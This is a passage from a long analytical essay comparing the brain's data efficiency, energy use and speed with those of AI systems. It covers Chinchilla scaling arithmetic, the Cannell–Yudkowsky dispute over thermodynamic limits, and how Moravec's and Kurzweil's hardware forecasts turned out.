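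Patel responds that preparation can't fully explain why people need less data, because models still need a lot of data after they have had it. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach an already trained model one skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This objection is fair for skills that have to last. But for learning within a prompt, preparation explains most of what people do without any new algorithm. It requires the computation of one large training run, and every copy of the model can share the result.

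### How far can size go?

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Patel estimates that today's largest models have about 5 trillion parameters, and the essay uses a figure of 10 trillion for one of them. Larger models generally learn more from each token, so the brain might learn from little data simply because it is big.

The usual way to estimate this effect is the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that the following formula predicted the results well:

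L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the experiments, and the exponents a and b set how quickly more parameters and more data reduce these extra losses.

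Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a bigger model has to make do with less data. To find the best split, one can replace D with C/6N, where C is the budget, and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the algebra, which gives

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters reduces the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. The loss due to size is therefore b/a times the loss due to data, and the two together come to

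(1 + b/a) · B/D^b

Now suppose the model could have unlimited parameters. The loss due to size disappears, so the loss due to data can grow to fill the whole amount without making the model any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this allows, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) · B/D^b

and so

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The answer is 8.5 with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give 7.1.

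Patel makes the same argument and rounds the answer to 10. Since people use thousands to millions of times less data than models, he concludes that scale can't explain the difference and that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". A brain also isn't infinitely large, and with the corrected constants, a model 20 times the size of a compute-optimal one (Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters) would still need about a quarter of the data.

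But the factor of 7 to 10 holds only for a model that started with the best split. Companies often train small models on much more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. The best ratio in Hoffmann and colleagues' work was about 20 tokens per parameter, and some models are trained on 2,000. At that ratio, nearly all the avoidable loss of a model with 10 billion parameters comes from its size. By the same reasoning, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 180. Some of the gap between people and machines therefore comes from a business decision. Even so, 180 is far below 10,000, the low end of the gap in words.

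### What the formula assumes

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, then tested their conclusions about the best split by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Applying the formula to a brain-sized network, let alone an infinite one, is still a very long extrapolation.

The formula also treats size and data as if each reduced the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this gives poor predictions for models with far too much or far too little data for their size. They did better by raising the sum to a power k:

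L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

In both main sets of training runs, k was below 0.5, whereas the original formula in effect sets it to 1.

Patel's conclusion that size can't replace data doesn't depend on the two terms being independent, though he gives that as his reason. Two models with the same sum inside the brackets have the same loss whatever k is, so the best split and the factor (1 + b/a)^(1/b) keep the same form, and only the exponents change. For the two complete sets of runs, the original formula gives factors of about 14 and 8, while the better formula, with k, gives about 8 and 3, which if anything makes size look less helpful.

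More data can also mean more use of the same data, which the formula ignores because Hoffmann and colleagues' models saw each token only once. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. They write the loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

Here D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η is the value of each, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as a fresh token). Their total benefit levels off as training continues. Based on the fitted constants, a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter can gain about as much from endless repetition as from having five times the fresh text. This limit falls as models get larger, so one can't simply multiply the gain from repetition by the gain from size.

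The formula also doesn't allow for better training methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried to train the best possible model on 200 million tokens, which is about as many words as a person hears or reads by adulthood. With ordinary methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the quirks of its training text too closely. Under the formula, that can't happen. Kim and colleagues fixed this by penalising large parameter values up to 30 times as heavily as usual. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited computation.

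The saving was larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Several models that went over 4 billion tokens repeatedly did better, once combined, than one trained in the usual way on 73 billion. All this costs extra computation, for the repeated passes and for training several models instead of one. (Some of it is needed only once. A single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.)

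A deeper problem with using the formula to compare people and machines is that it estimates how much data a language model needs to reach a given loss, and people are bad at predicting the next token. Language models had overtaken them by 2022, according to the essay. A person who understands a contract well may still be poor at guessing its next word, so a human learner has no clear place on the curve. Patel's calculation is good evidence that larger versions of the same models, trained in the same way, won't learn from a lifetime's words. But it can't show how much of the human advantage comes from the size of the brain, since the brain may make much better use of extra synapses than a language model does of extra parameters.

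### Imagining what would happen

An AI system can learn from less real experience by practising on its own predictions, an approach called model-based reinforcement learning. The system uses its observations to learn a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. It then tries out sequences of actions inside the model and adjusts its behaviour to favour those that lead to reward.

Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the computer game Minecraft this way. It trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play and did not play the game until it was tested. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and done worse. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the hours included a record of the player's key presses.

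Rats seem to learn models of their surroundings too. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats soon made as few wrong turns as others that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout without any reward. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from place cells, neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Just before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells often fired in an order that traced the route it was about to take. This looks like planning, though the recordings alone can't prove that the rat used the sequence to choose its route.

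People also plan in large steps. Someone who decides to take a train to another city doesn't first work out how to move each leg. A reader of the essay suggests that planning this way is an important part of human efficiency, and that few AI systems combine it with a learned model.

A system that imagines a thousand attempts for each real one needs less data but more computation, because it has to compute every imagined attempt. Better planning may well reduce the number of attempts, but nobody has shown by how much.

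Learned models haven't closed the gap in driving, either. Waymo and Tesla both train their systems in learned simulators but still use far more driving data than a person gets. The essay's explanation is that the car's computer limits the size of the network. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion four-bit parameters, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. This explanation may be right, but it would be more convincing if someone had trained a much larger network on less driving data.

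### Replay

Many AI programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. Brains do something similar. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later recordings showed whole routes being replayed at up to about 20 times the original speed. Rats also replay routes during short pauses while awake. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of brain activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats were slower to learn a maze, which suggests that replay helps with learning.

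A reader asked Byrnes whether people might run huge numbers of unconscious simulations much faster than real life, and Byrnes didn't find that plausible. A rough calculation supports him, at least for replay. If a person's brain replayed experience at 20 times normal speed through eight hours of sleep, it would cover 160 hours, ten times the person's waking hours that day. In Byrnes's example of AlphaZero, the program would simulate about 400,000 games for each real one. Replay can't supply practice on that scale, though the brain might rehearse in other ways that electrodes haven't picked up.

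If so, the brain gets more out of each rehearsal than AlphaZero did, or it needs fewer because it already knows so much.

### Innate rewards

A learner also needs a way to tell what counts as success. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company provide this for people, and they take up little room in the genome compared with a wiring diagram of the brain. Patel mentions researcher Adam Marblestone's suggestion that such goals were a more important discovery of evolution than the settings for learning.

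The best-understood part of the system uses dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. In experiments described by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in 1997, a monkey's dopamine neurons fired when it unexpectedly received juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice failed to arrive. They were signalling the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the one it got, which many AI learning programs use to update themselves. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found that monkeys prefer to know in advance how large a reward will be, even when they can't change it. The same neurons responded to the prospect of finding out, so the brain apparently treats some information as a reward in itself.

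Curiosity helps machines as well. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things right before scoring, and a program that learns only from its score may never start learning. Agent57, a program from 2020, also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. Curiosity got it past the problem of starting, but it still needed vastly more play than a person does.

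A simple curiosity reward is easy to add to an AI system, but drives that evolution tuned over millions of years, such as an infant's interest in faces, may take a search that uses a lot of compute to reproduce. According to the essay, Byrnes himself doubts that rewards account for much of the gap. He thinks the main difference is an undiscovered kind of model-based learning.

### The unknown learning rule

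Nobody knows how the brain determines which synapses to change. Language models learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the model's output to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. To do the same, a brain would need backward signals that match the strengths of its forward connections. It would also need to keep forward and backward signals separate and coordinate changes across many regions. Neuroscientists have found no mechanism that clearly does this.

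Neuroscientists know something about how single synapses change. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo showed that a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Other changes take hold faster and cover longer periods. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that one strong electrical event in a mouse's neuron could turn it into a place cell by strengthening inputs that had been active seconds earlier, which is learning from a single experience, at least for places. Neither result explains how billions of cells adjust together so that a person gets better at chess.

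Researchers have proposed several learning rules that brains could plausibly follow. None of them does better than backpropagation on the tasks that AI companies care about, and some need extra networks or many passes for each update. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that a rule suited to slow, noisy cells is unlikely to have an advantage on chips. This may be right, but the evidence is thin, because the proposed rules are guesses and nobody has identified the one that brains actually use.

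### Byrnes and the essay's author

The essay argues that these explanations together are enough. People arrive well prepared, have larger networks, and practise in imagination, while companies have had little reason to economise on text. A handful of pieces are still missing, but researchers already know roughly how to build most of them. According to the essay, most will probably save data by using more computation, as in a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues. They trained a model to write new documents related to the ones it had, then added these to the training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but it took extra computation to train the model that wrote the documents and to run it.

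Byrnes agrees that many comparisons are unfair, and says he never meant to compare thirty hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. But he thinks existing programs would still fall short even if they first had a childhood's worth of experience. He concedes that it is consistent to describe the brain as an enormous language model that is efficient because of its size. He rejects that description because brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers. He also says that brains don't learn by true imitation. Training directly adjusts a language model to produce the words people wrote, whereas a child who hears a sentence must still want to say it and work out how.

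Byrnes and the author disagree less than this suggests, since both expect a better algorithm. In the comments, the author accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a general model of the world that a system can keep updating. The two disagree about how different the new algorithm will be from current ones and whether it will need more computation or much less. Byrnes expects it to need less mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly because of how little data people use.

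Most of the experiments support the author's claim that learning from less data takes more computation, since repetition, combined models, synthetic documents and imagined practice all use extra computation to get more out of each example. Lee and colleagues' grids are a small exception. The experiments give weaker support to the author's other claim, that the known explanations are adequate. In language, the measured reductions in data are mostly between fivefold and twentyfold, while the gap in words between people and models is at least 10,000-fold. Preparation could account for the rest, since it made such a difference in Dubey's game, but nobody has measured how much text a childhood of seeing and touching things could replace. Until someone does, how much of the gap is due to an unknown algorithm is a matter of judgement.

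Patel and the essay agree that AI companies may not have to wait for an explanation of why people need less data. Patel argues that although a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one would never be worth training, a model that needs to do so can still pay for itself once the company spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He expects this to work less well in jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, among which he includes software engineering.

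## How much room is there above the brain's efficiency?

Headroom is the gap between what the brain achieves on some measure and what physics or better design would allow. A machine could beat the brain by using less energy per operation, running faster, using more total power and hardware, or learning from less data.

We can't tell from any kind of headroom alone how much more intelligent a machine could be. John von Neumann's brain presumably used about 20 watts and had neurons that fired no faster than other people's, yet he could do mathematics that most people can't follow. Adding more of a resource can also bring diminishing returns. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, with its corrected exponents, giving a language model a thousand times as many parameters divides the part of its loss due to limited size by only about 11, and nobody has a formula for converting loss into intelligence.

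### What counts as an operation

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, the preprint of their energy audit, put the energy a neuron uses to compute at about 10⁸ times the physical minimum per bit. A rough calculation from their figures gives a similar answer. They assign 0.2 watts to computation in the cortex and estimate that each neuron handles about 7 bits a second. With 16 billion neurons, that comes to

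0.2 ÷ (16 × 10⁹ × 7) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit

or about 6 × 10⁸ times the Landauer limit at body temperature. Levy and Calvert still describe the neuron's use of energy as optimal. They mean that it gets the most bits per joule once the cost of communication is included, not that it comes near the physical limit.

Other researchers find almost no room for improvement. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts an operation each time a proton shifts inside the voltage sensor of an ion channel. By this count, the cortex performs 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, each using the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit, for a total of about 3.6 watts.

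Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and scaled up the results. They estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. But if each FLOP erased one bit, that much computation would need only about 0.02 watts at Landauer's limit, a thousandth of the brain's power. To get 79%, they must have counted many bit erasures per FLOP or attributed very little of the brain's power to computation.

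The estimates differ by eight orders of magnitude mainly because they count different things. Levy and colleagues had themselves predicted in 2014 that one aspect of neural computation runs close to the physical limit. But a proton's movement only helps to open a channel, and a neuron needs many open channels to produce a spike. Counting every electron that moves when a transistor switches would make a computer chip look more efficient too. Figures for larger units of work, such as a signal that reaches another cell, are more useful for comparing brains with machines.

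### Yudkowsky and Cannell

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He pointed out that neurons must pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. By contrast, he thought the enzyme that makes ATP, which has evolved for more than 1.5 billion years, might be close to 100% efficient.

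Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has specialised in deep learning and graphics processors, argued instead in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the energy limits for a computer of its size. He later attacked Yudkowsky's claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, because Yudkowsky had used it to argue that AI could become far more efficient than people.

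Cannell first argues that a reliable computer needs about 50 times the Landauer limit in energy for each bit. At room temperature the limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A switch using that little energy gives the wrong output about 49% of the time. Using 0.1 electronvolts lowers the error rate to about 1%, and 1 electronvolt makes errors extremely rare.

He then estimates the energy of a single synaptic operation. Cannell treats a spike's effect at a synapse as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the synaptic weight, with a precision of about eight bits. The synapse does this with ions, and the number that cross the membrane varies at random. If N ions cross on average, the typical variation is √N, which is 1/√N of the total. Eight bits distinguish 256 levels, so the synapse needs roughly 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell uses 100,000, at about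 0.1 electronvolts each:

100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 electronvolts ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the brain's synapses would together need at least 0.16 watts. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt and notes that the number of ions is close to neuroscientists' estimates for a typical synapse.

The result depends heavily on precision. By the same reasoning, five bits would take only about 1,000 ions, or 64 times fewer, and most estimates of synaptic precision are around five bits or less. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but thinks the more precise ones account for most of the energy.

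Finally, Cannell estimates the energy needed to send signals. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses around 1 electronvolt to pass on one bit reliably. That is roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 if the wire runs at a lower voltage with error correction. Wires in real chips use about that much. The same rule gives another 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's fibres. Cannell takes the brain's total power to be 10 watts, so he concludes that a conventional machine of the same size couldn't improve on it much.

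Cannell and Yudkowsky are closer than they seem on how much energy a synapse uses. Cannell's figure of 10,000 electronvolts for one multiplication is half a million times the Landauer limit for one bit, the same ratio Yudkowsky gives. The match may be a coincidence, since the passage Cannell quotes doesn't include a calculation. Even so, the estimated room for improvement over the brain depends heavily on whether a synapse uses that energy to do one bit of useful work or a whole multiplication.

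### Does a computer have to waste the energy in its signals?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, objects to each step of Cannell's argument. Representing a bit reliably may take 1 electronvolt, but a computer doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, it can recover everything except the Landauer minimum.

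A machine could also multiply digitally instead of with noisy ions. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them means erasing at most 16 bits, which an ideal machine could do with about 0.32 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure for the same multiplication at about 6,000 electronvolts. Current multiplying circuits also erase intermediate results, though, and avoiding this would take a very different design.

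Moving a bit, as wires do, requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and someone could recover the energy used to set it moving when it slows down.

Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy in their signals into heat. Brains are computers of this kind, as are all the chips people know how to mass-produce. He expected more exotic machines to beat the brain eventually, but doubted that they would be practical soon. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

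The dispute therefore depends on an engineering assumption, that future computers will have to discard the energy in their signals. If so, the brain may be a fairly good guide to what is achievable, but otherwise thermodynamics allows machines many orders of magnitude more efficient. Superconducting wires, which carry current without resistance, already exist, although they need strong cooling.

Physicists disagree about how much reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could help. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert told Carlsmith that it doesn't get around Landauer's limit. He said that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing everything it stored during the computation, which cancels the savings.

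Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, was sceptical of such objections in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). A reversible computer must erase bits to take in new inputs and write new outputs. But most interesting calculations use far more memory for intermediate steps, and a computer can clear that memory by undoing the steps. Riedel thought this might make a calculation take only two or three times as long. He added that it isn't worth doing yet, because current chips lose thousands of times kT (the thermal energy in Landauer's formula) per operation for other reasons.

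Wolpert and Riedel both expected the brain's computation to be far from Landauer's limit. Riedel gave the example of biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to send about five bits. Wolpert said a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send one bit along its fibre. He contrasted this with ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, which he had found to be only about a hundred times less efficient than the limit.

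This supports Yudkowsky on the thermodynamic limit, but it doesn't settle what engineers could build, since Wolpert also estimated that silicon computers are seven or eight orders of magnitude from the limit. Both conversations took place before Cannell wrote his post. Wolpert also described scientists as "basically clueless" about how the brain computes.

### The prize for checking Cannell's claims

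In April 2023, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited readers to examine Cannell's technical claims. One critic asked how the brain could be near any limit when carrying a single spike across a synapse takes thousands of neurotransmitter molecules, which the cells must then recover. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates its weight, and that a digital circuit that did all this would need about 100,000 electronvolts or more per operation.

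Another critic thought Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the gas isn't doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work. Even if each synapse needs all the energy it uses, a better-designed system might not need so many synapses. Cannell regarded this as a question about software, separate from the efficiency of the hardware, but the energy a thought requires depends on both.

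The most damaging objection concerned wires. Ege Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that broke Cannell's limit, and another entrant worked through an example. The cable was 100 metres long and carried a 1-watt signal at 5 billion cycles a second. More than 90% of the signal's power turned into heat on the way. The greatest rate at which a cable can carry information is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

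where B is the range of frequencies it carries, S is the power that arrives and N is the power of the noise. With only thermal noise, the answer is about 160 billion bits a second. The cable therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10.

The result hardly changes if the receiver wastes all the energy that reaches it, so it doesn't depend on recovering energy. The tile model therefore can't be a general law for wires, even in a conventional computer. But such a rigid cable would never fit on a chip, and the entrant attributed the higher losses of chip wiring to engineering constraints. Cannell's figures may still describe very small wires well.

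Steven Byrnes explained why the tile model is wrong. Suppose someone takes 0.1 nanoseconds to raise the voltage at one end of a wire 0.1 millimetres long. At half the speed of light, a signal travels 15 millimetres in that time, 150 times the length of the wire, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. No row of tiles passes a bit from one to the next, so there are no step-by-step erasures to which Landauer's principle would apply.

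In July 2023 *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced prizes of $150 each for Byrnes, Erdil, DaemonicSigil and spxtr. The judge, a self-described layman, rewarded new technical arguments and didn't rule on who was right. But the judge had previously given a talk supporting Cannell's view and was now "much more skeptical" of it. The judge thought the tile model was "likely invalid", though many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy still seemed sensible. This change of mind is weaker evidence than the cable calculation, which anyone can check.

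Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's efficiency is six orders of magnitude below the physical limit therefore looks plausible. Cannell's narrower claim, that today's kinds of chips won't beat the brain's energy efficiency by much, still holds up as a judgement about engineering.

### A million times faster?

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres a second, and neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Signals in a computer's wiring travel at about half the speed of light, and its processors run at about a billion cycles a second. Electronics is roughly a million times faster in both respects.

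Cannell accepts these figures and thinks the brain runs slowly because that saves energy. Transistors running at the brain's very low voltages could still switch about a thousand times as fast as neurons. But the power a network uses rises in proportion to how often its parts switch. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain drawing 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would draw 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. With only 10 watts available, a designer has to choose between a large, slow network and a small, fast one.

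Cannell thinks the large, slow network learns better, partly because a learner needs room to store its experience. He estimates that a person takes in about 10⁶ bits a second after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits over 10⁹ seconds. The brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, at five bits each, could store about 10¹⁵ bits. The match gives his view some support, but people don't keep a record of everything they see, and a good learner can store a pattern instead of every example of it.

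Memory limits speed as well. Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A thousand GPUs could hold the network and do enough arithmetic for a thousand copies. They couldn't run one copy a thousand times as fast, because without batching, their arithmetic circuits would mostly sit idle while weights loaded from memory.

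This limit can be tight. The V100 reads memory at 0.9 terabytes a second, so reading all 32 gigabytes of its memory takes about 36 milliseconds. A network that fills the memory and uses every weight at every step can therefore take only about 28 steps a second, even though the chip runs through more than a billion clock cycles in that time. Engineers can spread the network over more chips so that each has less to read, but the chips must then exchange more signals. They can also design the network to use only some of its weights at each step, as the brain does.

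From this, Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out how heavily this conclusion depends on the hardware being the same. An artificial brain on fast hardware could think much faster than a living one, so the conclusion doesn't rule out machines that think much faster than people.

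Cannell agrees that digital minds could run at very high speeds with enough energy. He estimates that GPT-4's network ran about 10,000 times as fast as a brain during training. But GPT-4 processed many passages at once during training, so that figure measures how much text it processed in total, not how quickly it could follow one line of thought. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, a second is only 11 to 15 times as fast as someone talking at 150 to 200 words a minute.

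Faster hardware may also make different methods possible. People can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes 10 to 100 steps. Cannell takes this as evidence that the brain's circuits use close to the minimum number of steps. But brains could not have evolved to use a method that took 100,000 steps in a row, because recognising one picture would take 17 minutes. A machine that took a microsecond per step would finish in a tenth of a second. Nobody knows whether useful methods of this kind exist for most of what people do.

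### A machine can be bigger than a skull

The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and the food our ancestors could find limited its energy use. Neither limit applies to a data centre, and the largest already has as much power as 47 million brains use. A machine can therefore waste most of its energy and still do more than a brain, much as an airliner uses far more energy than a bird but can carry more.

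Byrnes argued in the prize discussion that even a machine drawing 1,000 times as much power as the brain would be cheap to run. At 20 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $3 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage. Hardware would add to the cost, but the price of energy wouldn't be an obstacle to replacing an expensive worker.

Cannell answered that energy would still limit the number of such machines. He put the world's power supply at less than 5 terawatts, enough for fewer than 250 million machines of 20 kilowatts each, even if nobody used electricity for anything else. That would limit how many people the machines could replace, but it would hardly matter to someone who needed only a million machines.

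Chips were scarcer than electricity when Cannell and Byrnes were writing, and a large power budget doesn't help without enough hardware to use it. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that Nvidia's 2021 output could do as much arithmetic as 5 million brains. The discussion lowered that to about 5,000 brains when measured by memory, which Cannell considers the tighter limit.

Byrnes also imagined warehouses of living brains in vats, each much larger than a skull could hold and cooled by liquid at 1°C. Cannell objected that they would take too long to train. The idea is far from practical, but it shows that even if evolution had made neurons as efficient as possible, that wouldn't rule out something that thinks better than our brains, which have less room and worse cooling.

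Efficiency matters more for a machine that has to move. A walking robot can't easily carry a 20-kilowatt computer and the batteries to run it, and Cannell expects this to hold robots back. A robot could instead take instructions by radio from a computer elsewhere, if the connection was fast and reliable enough.

It is less certain how much a larger budget would increase ability. The simplest use is to run more copies of a machine that already works. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts at once, but a thousand ordinary mathematicians could not necessarily do what von Neumann did. A larger budget also allows a larger model or more attempts at a problem, and how much those help depends on the task.

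### Is the brain a floor for learning?

Flapping Airplanes calls the brain the floor, not the ceiling. For data, this could mean that a machine given the equivalent of what a child inherits can learn at least as much as a person from the same experience. The claim that machines could learn from even less data needs evidence beyond the brain's example.

Some of that evidence already exists for narrow tasks. EfficientZero V2 in Atari games and GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3 often needed no more new experience than people did. Even allowing for their imagined practice and earlier training, these results show that a task can be done with less new experience than an ordinary person needs.

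Cannell found no sign that the brain learns inefficiently for a system of its size and power. He compared people with an image-recognition program that first learned from unlabelled pictures, then matched human experts with about 100 labelled examples in each category of the ImageNet collection. He estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to look through all the labelled pictures once, though the program went over them several times.

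Cannell's comparison for the board game Go is less convincing. He estimates that a professional plays about 40,000 games in a career, and that AlphaZero matched a human champion after about the same number. But he bases the AlphaZero figure on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, or about 100 times as many as a professional plays, not counting the moves AlphaZero simulated during search.

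No general upper bound on sample efficiency exists unless someone specifies what the learner already knows. Suppose that one of M rules is correct, and that all of them are equally likely at the start. A yes-or-no observation provides at most one bit of information, so a learner needs on average at least

log₂ M observations

to identify the rule with certainty. For a million rules, that is about 20. Cannell describes an ideal learner that keeps every possible rule in memory and discards about half of them with each bit it observes. It needs very little data, but doubling the number of rules adds only one observation while doubling the memory it needs. In practice, such a learner would run out of memory long before it ran out of data.

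The answer also depends on the learner's prior. If the learner inherits a strong expectation that favours the correct rule, it may need only one or two observations to become confident, and if it inherits the rule itself, it needs none. But a prior can't help much with facts that have no pattern. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits of information, and no one, however intelligent, can work it out from less.

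An upper bound also depends on whether the learner can choose its observations. An engineer looking for a break in a cable with a million sections can find it in about 20 tests by testing the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the break, and so on. Testing at random places could take about a million tests. A child who asks questions and picks up objects has a similar advantage over a model that reads whatever text arrives next.

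To calculate how much more efficiently than humans a system could learn, researchers would have to specify the task, the accuracy required, the prior, the kinds of observation allowed and the amount of computation the learner could use. They can do this for a toy problem or a simple game, but nobody has done it for learning a language or practising law.

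## What can forecasters infer from the brain?

Forecasters can't infer from the brain's existence alone when AGI will arrive. To get a date, they have to add a premise that they can't get from neuroscience, such as that AI will appear once computers are as fast as brains. The date usually depends mainly on that premise. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

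In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ calculations a second. From the trend in computer prices, he expected that speed to cost $10 million by 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. In 1998 he raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book used 10¹⁶, which he expected supercomputers to reach by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020.

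| Forecast | Brain's speed | Predicted hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million by 2010 | A $5 million cluster at Virginia Tech reached it in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 by 2030 | A $700 graphics card reached it in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card reached it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Supercomputers by about 2010 | Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 |
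| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 by about 2020 | A $700 graphics card managed 3 × 10¹³ in 2020 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were, if anything, too cautious about arithmetic, but his 1998 figures also called for 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times what the 2025 card has. Home computers in 2020 were more than 200 times slower than Kurzweil had forecast. Nvidia rates the 2025 card at 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its lowest precision, and even at that rate $1,000 buys only about a sixth of the computing power Kurzweil expected.

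Forecasts of AI itself must also assume that the right software will follow soon after the hardware. Virginia Tech's cluster had the speed Moravec had specified, but nobody knew how to make it think. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with Moravec projecting strong AI for about 2010. In Moravec's book, that was the date for the supercomputer, and he expected robots with human intelligence to become common by about 2038. Hardware is now abundant. At the rated efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would support about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to 2.7 million brains at 10¹⁵ each. Yet in late 2026 most forecasters still placed AGI in the future.

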